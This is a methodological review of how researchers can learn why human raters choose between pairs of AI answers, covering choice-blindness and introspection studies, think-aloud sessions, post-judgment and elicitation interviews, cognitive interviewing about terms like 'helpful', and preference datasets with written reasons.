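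A separate experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* tested how wrong labels affect reward models. Flipping about 16% of labels for a small model, or 33% for a larger one, halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers. With 10% flipped, the small model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer who watched only accuracy could easily miss the damage. The swap experiment is not evidence that real labels contain this many errors, since raters had recorded their choices before the swaps.

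### What a long interview brings back

People might miss swaps because nobody gives them the time or help to remember what they chose. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with faces on 30 management and engineering students to test this. Each student was meant to get three swapped photographs. After two of those choices, the experimenter handed over the photograph and immediately asked why the student had chosen it. After the other, the photograph stayed face down while an interviewer helped the student recall making the choice, asking how they had looked at the faces without asking why they chose one.

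Students detected 33% of the swaps without the guided interview and 80% with it. The interviews lasted 17 to 45 minutes, while the ordinary explanations usually took less than a minute. The longer delay gave students more time to forget the face, so the interview probably helped them remember it.

The size of the improvement is less certain. The 80% includes students who said that they had noticed something only after the experiment, in some cases after the researchers had revealed the trick. Immediate detections rose from 10% to 32%, which is still a threefold increase, but the second figure is only eight cases out of 25. (The paper gives slightly different totals in different places.)

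The interviewer also knew which photographs were swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that this could do little harm, because the interviewer never described the faces and anyone can check the transcripts. But a transcript would not show an expectant look from the interviewer as the student turned over the photograph. A second interviewer who did not know about the swap would have been a better safeguard, but the researchers rejected this option, partly to stay close to the original experiment.

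I would also separate remembering a choice from knowing its cause. After picturing a face for half an hour, a student is likely to notice that the photograph shows somebody else. Petitmengin and colleagues infer that the students' accounts of how they chose were also reliable, but a student could remember a face perfectly and still be wrong about what made it attractive.

Their own results also call for caution. Of the four students they discuss who missed the swap even after the long interview, three gave accounts they describe as particularly detailed and consistent, so a detailed account doesn't guarantee that a person will recognise their own choice. The students who missed the swap had all chosen by their general feeling about a face, while most of those who noticed had at least partly compared particular features. If raters are similar, an interview may recover more from someone who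 compared two answers point by point than from someone who chose on a general impression.

### Knowing more than an onlooker

The best evidence that people can report what influenced them comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Across its five studies, 723 participants made choices and 421 others tried to work out how someone else had chosen. In two studies, people made 100 choices between imaginary homes to rent. In a third, they chose between real films. A table on the screen listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby.

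Afterwards, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers also estimated each attribute's weight from the choices alone. If someone nearly always chooses the larger home, however bad its kitchen, the estimated weight is high for size and low for the kitchen. If that person reports caring mostly about size, they have described their choices accurately.

The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had an easy task because they relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. Without such people, the averages fell only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average prediction was only 0.44.

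The other two studies used the test Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for judging that person's weights accurately. Observers did fairly well, but their correlations were lower than the participants' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people knew something about their choices that observers could not work out from the choices alone.

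People may infer that knowledge rather than get it from introspection. For example, someone who already knows that they hate small homes may infer that size must have affected their choice. Morris and colleagues do not rule this out, but they think it is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. A developer can use an accurate report whether or not it comes from introspection.

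People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. The researchers described three common shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone, and asked people which they had used. Between 35% and 47% got the whole combination right, while guessing would have produced about 17%. So a person may know that size mattered most but not exactly how they weighed it against the other attributes.

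Raters of AI answers may not be as accurate. Participants in these studies saw every attribute by name 100 times, and the researchers had told them to pay attention to how they were choosing. An AI answer does not list its length, formatting and confidence of tone for the rater. A rater can respond to an assertive tone without thinking of tone as a separate feature, and would then have no reason to mention it. Researchers could fit weights to raters' choices in a similar way, but they would first have to decide which features to measure.

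### When reports are more and less accurate

People tend to report an influence on their choice most accurately when they noticed it at the time and consider it a sensible reason. Home size meets both conditions, as do academic credentials when people judge someone's intelligence. A rater who checked a date and found it wrong can probably say so reliably. Bullet points are easy to notice, but a rater may not think of them as a reason for preferring an answer, or may not want to admit that they mattered when the instructions ask for accuracy. Raters are even less likely to give the order of the answers as a reason.

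People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson played the noise of a power saw outside a room where students were watching a film. The noise made no detectable difference to the students' ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating. A rater who complains about a spelling mistake may have chosen the other answer for a different reason. Counting how often raters mention a feature can therefore overstate its influence as well as understate it.

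Sometimes people identify the right factors but get cause and effect the wrong way round. In another experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, students watched an interview with a teacher who acted either warm or cold. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students found them attractive in the warm version and irritating in the cold one. Students who saw the cold version said that these traits had made them like him less, when their dislike of him had made the traits irritating. Something similar may have happened when crowdworkers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues marked irrelevant answers as less factual. A rater who lists several faults in an answer may have disliked it before finding them.

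Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped over time, because people forget what was in front of them and fall back on general ideas about why anyone would choose that way. Raters should find it easier to explain a choice soon after making it, with both original answers still on the screen. It also helps if they give a specific reason. A specific reason can still be false, as the morning star example shows, but a researcher can check it against the two answers, which isn't possible with a comment like "Good response. I like it".

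Even under good conditions, some people explain their choices much more accurately than others. In the studies of homes and films, accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues measured reasoning ability, attention, how much insight people thought they had into themselves, and other traits, but none reliably predicted who would be accurate. A developer therefore can't identify raters who give trustworthy reasons by asking how well they know themselves, and would have to compare each rater's reasons with their choices.

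## Having raters think aloud while they compare answers

Nisbett and Wilson left open whether people would know more about a choice while they were still making it. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed a theory of when people's reports can be trusted. People can say what they are already paying attention to, and doing so has little effect on their thinking. Asking them to explain themselves makes them think about things they would otherwise have ignored, which can change what they do.

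### What people can put into words

The theory starts from short-term memory, which holds only a few items at a time. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can report the carried 3 and the 315, because they need those numbers to finish the calculation, but not how they knew that 7 times 5 is 35, because that answer came to them without steps in between. On this account, the shoppers in the stocking experiment gave wrong reasons because they had never attended to the stockings' position, so they could only guess when the interviewer asked.

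Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation, which the table applies to raters.

| Level | What the rater does | Example | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voices a thought that is already in words | Mutters a date while checking it | None, not even a delay |
| 2 | Finds words for something non-verbal | Says "busy" at a screen full of bullets | Slower, and some thoughts go unsaid, but the thinking is largely the same |
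| 3 | Selects, explains or works out what to say | Says why B is better | Can change the thinking and the choice |

Raters mostly work with text, so much of their thinking may already be in words, though their impressions of layout or tone may not be. "Why do you prefer B?" is a Level 3 request. So is "Tell me whenever you notice the tone", because the rater has to keep watching for tone.

In a 1962 experiment cited by Ericsson and Simon, Gagné and Smith asked some participants to give a reason for every move they made in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs. Those participants solved the puzzle in fewer moves. A later experiment found the same improvement when people gave their reasons silently, so the improvement evidently came from having to find reasons rather than from speaking.

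They also cite a study closer to preference rating, in which psychologists made two rounds of clinical judgments. In the second round, some of them talked as they worked, and an experimenter asked for more explanation where it seemed useful. Those who talked took two or three times as long as those who worked silently. Their judgments were also less consistent between the two rounds, which suggests that they had begun to weigh the evidence differently. A rater who has to justify each step might likewise give more weight to whatever is easiest to justify.

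### Running a session

A search in December 2026 found no published study in which raters thought aloud while comparing pairs of AI answers. In one of the nearest studies, *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), people thought aloud while they answered health questions using web search and a chatbot. In another, *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India chose between two chatbots' advice, but the researcher asked them to justify the choice only afterwards. In a third, *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had three evaluators score chatbot answers and write explanations. The evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser, and a think-aloud might catch that sort of change as it happens. A developer who wants raters to think aloud while comparing answers will have to adapt the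 procedure from other tasks.

The session begins with a warm-up. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend simple exercises such as multiplying 24 by 36 aloud, because many people, especially students, expect to have to explain themselves. A rater who is thinking aloud properly says things like "carry the 2" and "one forty four". If the rater explains the method instead, as in "First I multiply the units, because that's easier", the researcher should repeat the instruction and try another sum. The rater then practises on one pair of answers to get used to talking while reading.

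For the real pairs, the researcher could read out an instruction like this:

> Choose the better answer as you would if you were working on your own. As you do, say whatever goes through your mind. You don't have to explain anything or use full sentences, but please keep talking.

The rater should also have the usual rating guidelines, since the aim is to study the usual task. Small additions to the instruction can make participants do more than think aloud. The instruction sheet in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026), a study of people using a chatbot, sensibly told participants that nobody was testing them, but it also asked them to do the tasks while "simultaneously describing your process", which invites commentary. In *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, a study of programmers reading code, participants had to tell the experimenter whenever they switched files. A screen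 recording can show when raters scroll or return to answer A without giving them anything extra to monitor.

When the rater goes quiet, the researcher says only "Please keep talking." Asking "Was it the length?" would suggest an answer. Even "What are you thinking?", which researchers in the programming study asked after 20 seconds of silence, may lead the rater to compose a reply for the researcher. Twenty seconds is also short for this task, since most people take over a minute to read a 300-word answer. A reminder at the end of an answer, or after a long pause with no scrolling, would interrupt less.

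Long answers may need a more structured version of thinking aloud. In *How do people interpret information about colorectal cancer screening*, researchers put 66 small red dots in a leaflet and asked readers to comment at each one, because this method had revealed more confusion and misunderstanding in earlier work. It would suit a study of whether raters understand an answer, but it is riskier for a study of preferences, because a rater who normally skims would have to stop at every dot, and a longer answer would have more dots and therefore more comments.

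The researcher records the rater's voice and screen, the final choice, and the time it took. The transcript should keep hesitations, because an "um, no" may be the only sign that a rater reconsidered. *Blending Queries and Conversations* left them out.

### Coding what the rater said

The researcher next splits the transcript into segments of one thought each. A segment is often only a few words long, since people thinking aloud rarely finish their sentences or correct their slips. Before coding the segments, it helps to list the ways a rater might choose between that pair of answers, such as doing a calculation, comparing their figures or looking only at the layout. The coders can then recognise a fragment like "plus thirty-two" as part of a calculation.

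A small scheme is enough to start with:

| Code | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Checks a claim | The rater tests a statement against memory, a calculation, a source or the other answer |
| Restates the request | The rater repeats or interprets what the user asked for |
| Length or format | The rater remarks on size, headings, lists or layout |
| Tone | The rater reacts to warmth, confidence, flattery or style |
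| Guesses the researcher's wishes | The rater wonders which choice the researcher or employer expects |
| Other | The rater reads aloud, announces a choice or says something else |

The following transcript is invented. The user is baking a cake and asks what 180°C is in Fahrenheit. Answer A says that it is 356°F and that 350 on the dial is close enough. Answer B gives the same figures but opens with "Great question!" and adds headings, a note on preheating and a tip about fan ovens.

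| | Invented segment | Code |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | "one eighty, Fahrenheit, cake" | Restates the request |
| 2 | "A… three fifty-six" | Other (reading) |
| 3 | "times nine, over five, three twenty-four… plus thirty-two, yep" | Checks a claim |
| 4 | "B… whoa, long" | Length or format |
| 5 | "great question, ugh" | Tone |
| 6 | "same number" | Checks a claim |
| 7 | "headings… easy to find" | Length or format |
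| 8 | "guess you'd want the fuller one" | Unclear |
| 9 | "B, yeah" | Other (choice) |

This rater checked the arithmetic and saw that the answers agreed, so accuracy can't be why B won, which we couldn't have learned from a label alone. Segment 8 is hard to code because "you" could mean the researcher or anyone baking a cake. In the first case the rater is trying to please an employer, and in the second they are judging usefulness, as the task requires. The coder should mark the segment as unclear and leave the question for an interview.

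The codes record what the rater talked about, but not whether it was a good reason. Segment 7 is about headings, but it is also about how easily the user could find the temperature. The counts don't measure importance either. The rater made two remarks about length or format and one about tone, but either topic could have mattered more, or they could have mattered equally.

Two people should code at least some of the transcripts separately, without seeing which answer the rater chose. Otherwise a coder who knows that B won may read approval into a neutral remark about B. In the example, the researcher would have to remove segment 9 first. A common measure of agreement is kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

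$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of segments that the coders labelled the same way, and $p_e$ is the share they would be expected to label the same way by chance. If they agree on 80% of segments and would be expected to agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6.

### Same answer, different thinking

Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, used think-aloud to check whether people reached right answers by reflection. They gave 201 people ten questions designed to tempt them into a mistake. One example is "If you pass the runner in second place, what place are you in?" "First" comes easily to mind, but the answer is second. Psychologists usually score such tests as if a right answer shows reflection and the tempting wrong answer shows a lack of it.

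Of the participants, 149 thought aloud, 47 in person and 102 online. Coders looked for signs that a person had reconsidered their first response or given a reason for or against an answer. Among right answers, 19.8% in person and 31.5% online showed no such sign. Among tempting wrong answers, 28.5% in person and 24.2% online did show one, as when someone said "1st … or is that a trick?" and then settled on first anyway. The usual scoring assumes that people reflected if they answered correctly and didn't if they gave the tempting wrong answer. That assumption was mostly right, but it was wrong often enough to matter for individual answers. Preference labels have the same limitation because they too record only the rater's choice.

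Coders agreed only moderately on these judgments in the in-person study, with a kappa of 0.59 for reconsidering and 0.43 for giving reasons. Only the lead researcher coded the online recordings. Agreement was much higher, at 0.82, on whether someone had mentioned seeing the questions before, which is easier to recognise. In about 27% of the in-person recordings, people said this without being asked, with remarks such as "I've seen these questions on TikTok", and they did much better on the test. Raters thinking aloud could likewise reveal that they recognise a prompt or know which model tends to write in a certain style.

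### Whether talking changes the choice

*Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked during a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had almost no average effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), while describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. Both tended to slow people down. Ericsson was testing his own theory, which predicts this result, but he had far more data than he and Simon had in 1980.

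Thinking aloud can have large effects on particular tasks even when its average effect is near zero. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested 24 students on four kinds of problem. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students chose between gambles, and lowered it by 14 points when they added three three-digit numbers in their heads. It had no significant effect on accuracy in anagrams or visual puzzles, or across all four tasks combined.

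The gambles are the most relevant task because students had to compare two options. One might offer a 32% chance of $6.90 and the other a 54% chance of $4.30. Students earned a small bonus for picking the option with the higher expected payoff, here the second ($2.32 versus $2.21). So the experiment showed that talking made students better at a calculation, but did not test whether it changed which gamble they liked. Each condition had only six students per task, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

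Even so, Ericsson and Simon's theory did not predict the result. The gambles were already in words and numbers, so talking might have slowed the students down but should not have changed their choices. Russo and colleagues suggest that students took fewer shortcuts because someone would hear their mistakes. For the addition task, they suspect that talking interfered with remembering the partial sums. They also mention that hearing oneself speak can help memory, and that talking through many problems may teach people better methods.

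More recent evidence is mostly reassuring. Byrd and colleagues did not detect any difference in performance between the 47 people who thought aloud in person and the 52 who worked silently, though a modest effect could go undetected in groups of that size. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 640 people think aloud during an arithmetic game. These participants solved 49% of problems, compared with 53% for a silent group on the same problems (p = 0.067).

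All of these studies measured performance on tasks with right answers. Preference judgments often have no agreed right answer, so thinking aloud could change a rater's choices without any drop in accuracy to reveal it. The direction of the change is hard to predict. Raters who know someone is listening might check more facts and rely less on an answer's length, and the sessions would then make everyday rating look more careful than it is. But talking might also make it harder for raters to remember answer A while reading answer B, so they would rely more on general impressions.

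Russo and colleagues recommend including a silent control group, which seems essential for preference judgments. The researcher randomly assigns raters to talk or work silently on the same pairs, then compares how often each group picks each answer. The researcher can also usefully compare how often each group picks the longer answer or the one with the factual error, because shifts in opposite directions on different pairs could cancel out. When choices are split about evenly, reliably detecting a shift of five percentage points takes about 1,600 judgments in each group, so a small study can rule out only large effects. Slower judgments matter less than changed choices, unless raters normally work under time pressure.

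### What silence means

Length may affect a rater's choice even if the rater never mentions it. Ericsson and Simon (1980) give several reasons why people leave things out. One is that some mental processes, such as recognising a familiar face, produce a result without any steps a person could report. A rater may recognise a "good answer" in the same way and be unable to say which features made it look good.

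Practice makes people more likely to leave out part of their thinking when they think aloud. In one experiment, people solved a long series of anagrams whose letters were all scrambled in the same order. When an anagram had two solutions, they tended to find the one that fitted the pattern, but they didn't report noticing any pattern. Someone who has rated thousands of AI answers may also have developed habits that they no longer notice. New raters might say more, but their thinking could differ from that of the experienced raters who supply most of the labels.

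People stop talking when a task becomes difficult. A rater may fall silent while trying to decide whether two technical claims conflict, then start talking again about the formatting. The transcript would then contain more about formatting even if the rater had spent most of the time on the claims. Marking the silences and checking what was on the screen during them helps to avoid misjudging what the rater focused on. Some raters will also keep thoughts to themselves, especially "I can't be bothered to read all this".

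The results of Byrd and colleagues need the same caution. They classed a person who said only "2nd" as unreflective, but that person might have thought of "first" and silently rejected it. Some of the right answers they counted as unreflective may therefore have involved reflection.

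## Interviewing raters after the judgment

An interviewer could ask the rater in the cake example who "you" meant in "guess you'd want the fuller one". The interview can't affect the judgment, because the rater has already made it in silence.

An interviewer may ask what happened while a rater compared a particular pair of answers, or what the rater generally takes a word like "helpful" to mean. A rater who barely remembers the comparison may still be able to explain the word. Questions about meaning can also make the rater think of definitions that may have played no part in the judgment, so an interviewer who covers both topics in one session should ask about the particular judgment first.

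### Replaying the judgment

Playing back a screen recording is a simple way to help a rater remember. It shows what the rater scrolled past and where the mouse went, and an eye tracker can add a dot showing where the rater looked. The rater watches the recording and says what they were thinking at the time. The interviewer can pause it where the rater went back to answer A, or stopped moving for a while, and ask "What was going on here?"

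Most of the evidence on this method comes from usability tests, in which people try out a website or other product so its designers can find faults. *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests* (Hertzum, 2024) reviews this research. In one study it cites, Olsen and colleagues found that people said more and revealed more faults when they watched a replay than when they relied on memory alone. Elbabour and colleagues found that eye-tracking replays helped people recall details, but Elling and colleagues found that these replays revealed no more faults than plain video. A developer could therefore reasonably start with an ordinary screen recording.

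Guan and colleagues checked people's later reports against a record of their eye movements. The parts of the screen that people mentioned matched where they had looked in 88% of cases. Another 9% were misstatements, and 3% were fabrications, in which people mentioned something they had not looked at. This suggests that people usually remember what they looked at, but it doesn't show whether they know what swayed them.

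### Reporting afterwards or thinking aloud

Hertzum combined 42 comparisons, from 29 studies, between people who thought aloud during a task and people who reported their thoughts afterwards. The table gives the main differences, in standard deviations, except where there was essentially no difference.

| Outcome | Reporting afterwards, compared with thinking aloud | Comparisons | Statistically significant? |
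|---|---|---:|---|
| Success at the task | About the same | 16 | No |
| Time spent on the task | Shorter by 0.43 | 9 | Yes |
| Total time, including the report | Longer by 2.09 | 6 | No |
| Number of faults found | About the same | 14 | No |
| Share of remarks that explain something or describe a problem | Higher by 1.27 | 4 | No |

Only the difference in task time is well established. Reports made afterwards may contain more explanation, but the four studies disagree. In the study by McDonald and colleagues, explanations and descriptions of problems made up 44% of remarks made afterwards and 14% of those made during the task, while two other studies found almost no difference. More explanation would not always help, because people may think of some of it only while watching the replay. A designer can still use a good criticism of a website that someone thought of then, but an explanation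 a rater thought of afterwards could mislead a developer who wants to know how the rater chose.

Memory fades, and people can fill the gaps without noticing. Ohnemus and Biers found that people who reported 24 hours after a task talked for as long as those who reported immediately, and that designers found the two groups' comments equally valuable. The delayed group may still have remembered less, since a plausible reconstruction could take just as long to tell. Conrad and Blair, in *Aspects of data quality in cognitive interviews* (2004), warn that interviewers who press for details a person can't supply may get rationalised or embellished ones.

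Interviewing raters after every pair would reach them while their memories are fresh, but it could change their later judgments. Willis and McDonald found that people who reported after each task worked more slowly and made more errors than people who reported once at the end. A safer method would be to let raters finish a short set and then ask about the last pair, without telling them beforehand which pair they will discuss.

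Some people also dislike watching themselves. Franz and colleagues stopped three of five replay sessions with frail elderly people because the participants found it stressful to see their own mistakes. Raters who worry about losing work may find it stressful too.

### The elicitation interview

Petitmengin and colleagues used a more demanding method, the elicitation interview, in their experiment with swapped photographs. In this method, which Pierre Vermersch first developed in France, the interviewer helps a person relive one specific experience and describe it step by step. Students noticed 80% of the swaps after such an interview and 33% without one.

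With a rater, the interviewer would hide both answers, so that the rater can't just comment on what is on the screen, and proceed roughly like this:

1. Ask the rater to go back to the moment when the two answers appeared, and to recall what they could see and hear. Wait until they seem to be remembering. Petitmengin and colleagues look for slower speech, a gaze that drifts away from the interviewer, and concrete details told in the first person.
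2. Ask "What happens first?" and then "What happens next?" until the rater reaches the choice.
3. Go through each stage again in more detail. If the rater says "I looked at B", ask "How do you go about looking at it?"
4. At the point of decision, ask "How did you know that you had chosen?" and "What had happened just before?"
5. If the rater starts to generalise, as in "I always like clear answers", return to the occasion: "And with this pair, when you get to B, what do you do?"

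The interviewer never asks "why", because that invites a justification, and never mentions a feature before the rater does. "Did you notice the headings?" would break the second rule. Even experts find that rule hard to follow. When a student mentioned looking at a woman's eyes, Petitmengin and colleagues recommended asking, among other questions, whether the student was focused only on the eyes or perhaps saw the whole face. "What do you see at that moment?" would be safer because it doesn't suggest any answers.

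The guided accounts averaged 2,900 words, compared with 208 for the ordinary explanations. The ordinary explanations mostly listed what the student liked, such as a smile, while the guided accounts also described how the student had compared the faces. Some students had looked back and forth between the photographs, while others had kept the first face in mind and laid it over the second "like a tracing". A rater guided in the same way might report reading all of answer A but only checking B for anything that A had left out.

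It is hard to know how much of such an account is memory. The students had taken about three seconds to choose, and one described an urge to step back from a face with the right foot, not the left, which nobody can check. But some of what they said matches the recorded times. Choices that students described as immediate had taken 1.2 seconds on average, and those they described as difficult had taken 4.5 seconds.

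Petitmengin and colleagues suggest comparing such accounts with recordings of eye movements, which they did not have. A researcher studying raters could similarly interview the rater first and then compare the account with the screen recording. Showing the rater the recording first would spoil the comparison, because it would supply the details the rater was supposed to remember. Since a single choice can take up to 45 minutes to discuss, the method suits a few puzzling judgments, such as those where a careful rater preferred an answer with an obvious error.

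### What raters take "helpful" to mean

Developers differ in how closely they define the words that raters have to apply. Bai and colleagues, describing Anthropic's RLHF research in 2022, wrote that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit (quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, 2026). The guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, are much stricter. Raters had to score helpfulness from 0 to 3 without considering harm, and to give a bare refusal 0. A highly structured and detailed answer was supposed to get a fairly high score even if it raised ethical concerns, so a rater who rewarded headings may have been following instructions.

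Suppose someone writes, "I've failed my driving test for the third time. What now?" Answer A explains how to book another test and what to practise. Answer B sympathises and points out that many good drivers needed several attempts. One rater thinks "helpful" means informative and picks A, while another thinks it means kind and picks B. Each would make the same choice again next week, so both would pass any check of their own consistency.

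The developer would see only that the raters disagree, and might conclude that they have different values. Ghafouri and colleagues note that personalising the system may make sense if the raters' values differ, but that if they have only understood the question differently, the question needs fixing. Statistical comparisons between groups of raters can show that people respond to a word differently, but an interviewer can find out what each rater took it to mean.

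A recent study from another field shows how easily people understand the same wording differently. In *The Serendiptionnaire*, Binst and Smets (2026) developed a questionnaire about lucky finds on platforms such as TikTok and Spotify and tested it in 27 cognitive interviews. Two people took "interest" to mean a taste they already had and "curiosity" to mean being drawn to something new, while a third understood the words the other way round. Another took "outside my typical preferences" to mean content she would rather not see. Many ignored the introduction even with the researcher sitting next to them, so raters may ignore long guidelines too.

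### Questions to ask

Survey researchers may probe an answer by asking the person to paraphrase the question, give an example, decide a borderline case, or say how sure they were. It helps to use more than one kind of probe, because some people can apply a word sensibly but can't define it, while others can recite the official definition but then apply a different one.

The following guide adapts these probes to preference judgments. The interviewer would use it after the rater has finished judging for the day, so that thinking about definitions doesn't affect any more labels.

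1. In your own words, what is your job when you compare two answers?
2. What does "helpful" mean to you in this task?
3. Can you describe an answer you saw today that was especially helpful? What was helpful about it?
4. What would make an answer harmful?
5. Someone asks how to open a locked car without the key. One answer politely refuses, and the other gives clear steps. Which is more helpful? Which is more harmless?
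6. Someone who sounds upset asks a factual question. One answer is kind but vague, and the other is accurate but cold. Which is more helpful?
7. How do you decide which answer is better overall when one is more helpful and the other is more harmless?
8. What else, if anything, do you consider when you decide which is better overall?
9. How sure were you about the last pair you judged? What made you more or less sure?
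10. Which part of the instructions, if any, is hard to apply?

The interviewer asks the open questions before presenting the borderline cases because the cases introduce new ideas. A rater who has just read about a refusal is more likely to mention refusals when asked what "harmful" means. The interviewer can follow up any reply with "Can you say more about that?"

Question 5 has a right answer under the guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V*. The clear steps are more helpful even if they are dangerous, so a rater who calls the refusal more helpful is not applying the guidelines. Under Anthropic's looser approach, either answer would be acceptable and the interviewer would just record it. Binst and Smets describe a similar distinction drawn by Gordon Willis, a leading authority on cognitive interviewing. Researchers taking the descriptive approach document how people understand a question, while those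 taking the reparative approach also rewrite it until people understand it as intended. Binst and Smets took the reparative approach over three rounds, with nine new people in each. Whether rewritten instructions would produce better preference labels is a separate question.

Asking raters what they understood may be more informative than asking for their reasons. Conrad and Blair, citing earlier research, note that people are worse at reporting on their thinking when the question is "why" or asks for a preference than when they answered by, say, remembering and counting events. Asking raters what "helpful" means avoids part of that difficulty. But the interviewer still has to interpret the answer, and trained listeners often disagree about what they have heard.

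### Listeners disagree about what they heard

Conrad and Blair measured this disagreement in 40 cognitive interviews about a draft survey. Four experienced interviewers used their usual methods, and four less experienced ones learned to ask a follow-up question only when the respondent had hinted at a problem, for example by hesitating or changing an answer. Four coders then listened to all the recordings and noted any problems respondents had with the questions.

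Interviewers and coders often disagreed about whether there had been a problem. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, averaged only 0.31. For every 100 questions asked, at least one coder heard a problem 42 times, but at least two coders heard the same problem only 9 times, and all four did so less than once. A developer who rewrites the rating guidelines because one analyst heard confusion in one interview could easily be responding to a problem that doesn't exist.

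Agreement was higher for the restricted interviews (0.38) than for the conventional ones (0.24). The experienced interviewers asked about four times as many follow-up questions and reported 1.5 times as many problems. More than a third of their follow-ups were about the meaning of particular terms that the respondent had shown no sign of misunderstanding. One respondent had already explained a question about how police treat domestic violence, but the interviewer still asked what "just a family matter" meant. A clumsy reply might suggest confusion even if the respondent had understood the phrase in context.

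The experiment doesn't show which method is better, because the two groups of interviewers differed in experience as well as technique, and nobody had an independent way to tell which problems were real. Interviewers who ask fewer questions may also miss real problems. A rater who confidently takes "helpful" to mean "kind" won't hesitate, so the interviewer would have no cue to ask about it. It makes sense to ask every rater what they take the main terms to mean, and to keep improvised follow-ups for moments when the rater seems unsure.

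Researchers agree more when they look across many interviews. In a 2009 article, *Sources of Error in Cognitive Interviews*, Conrad and Blair again found little agreement among judges about individual remarks, but the judges were fairly consistent about which questions most needed repair. A developer could have two people code the interviews separately, then revise a term only if both find that several raters misunderstood it. In a 2009 *Response paper* on cognitive interviewing, Willis urged researchers to pay more attention to how they analyse interviews and to report their analysis in more detail.

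### Leading questions and the wish to please

Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, tested how easily an interviewer can lead someone to a particular answer. They analysed 67 interviews about a draft health survey. One survey question asked how important it was that people are judged by their own actions and not by those of their relatives. Interviewers then asked some respondents whether they had thought mainly about the judgments of strangers, a leading probe that suggested an unlikely interpretation. They asked others an open question about who they had pictured doing the judging.

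Respondents who got leading probes accepted the unlikely interpretation 45% of the time, alone or with another interpretation, while those who got open probes volunteered it 23% of the time. Almost all of this difference came from people without a bachelor's degree, who accepted it 53% of the time after leading probes but volunteered it only 21% of the time after open ones. Among graduates, the figures were 31% and 26%.

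Conrad and colleagues considered whether people agree out of politeness or because agreeing takes less effort than working out what they had actually thought. The difference by education fits the effort explanation better. The researchers also expected more agreement from Latino respondents, partly because of cultural norms of politeness, but did not find it. This was a weak test because only ten respondents were non-Latino white.

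Interviewers evidently use leading probes in practice too. None of the probes in Paul Beatty and Willis's 2007 classification names a specific problem, but Conrad and colleagues say that, in their experience, interviewers sometimes improvise questions that do. Researchers interviewing raters will be most tempted to do this when they already suspect the cause of a preference. If they ask "Did you prefer B because it was longer?", a rater who never thought about length may well say yes, and one who did may say no because the guidelines say that length shouldn't count.

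Paid raters have more reason than survey respondents to say what the interviewer wants to hear. If they think the interview is a performance review, they will probably say they check every fact. It would help if someone other than their supervisor asked the questions, the report left out raters' names, and the interviewer promised that nothing they say will affect their pay. The interviewer can also explain that the interview is meant to test the instructions, so a rater who admits to being confused is doing the job well.

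### Interviews with AI raters so far

A limited search in December 2026 found no published study that interviewed preference raters about their criteria. The search did not cover the wider literature on data workers, where such interviews may exist.

The closest study found is *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), in which an AI system interviewed people immediately after they had chatted with a model. It asked, among other things, whether the model had understood them, met their needs and seemed credible. The researchers checked a sample of the interviews and found that the AI interviewer had covered most of the planned topics. Users often referred back to their conversation with the model, and did so more than the interviewer did. This suggests that an interview straight after the event can keep people talking about a specific experience. But these people were discussing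 their own conversation with one model, not explaining how they had chosen between two answers under someone else's instructions.

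## Collecting written or spoken reasons with each judgment

Written reasons are the quickest way to ask raters why they chose an answer. Typing a sentence takes well under a minute, while an elicitation interview about one choice can take 45 minutes. Developers have already collected written reasons for tens of thousands of comparisons. Anyone collecting them has to decide what form the reason should take, when to ask for it, and whether to ask every time.

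### Datasets that include reasons

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) released what they believe was the first open general-purpose preference dataset with reasons written by people. It contains 7,118 pairs of answers, and three to five people judged most of them. Each rater scored both answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before saying which answer was better, by how much, and why.

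Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is much larger, with 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 raters. Raters were asked to explain each preference in one or two sentences, or 10 to 50 words in English. They could search the web to check facts but could not use language models.

Raters can also give their reasons aloud. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages. Its raters worked on smartphones and recorded an explanation for each choice. Many came from rural and marginalised communities, and talking was probably easier for them than typing a paragraph in a language like Odia. Three people judged each of 21,690 pairs, so a complete set would contain 65,070 recordings.

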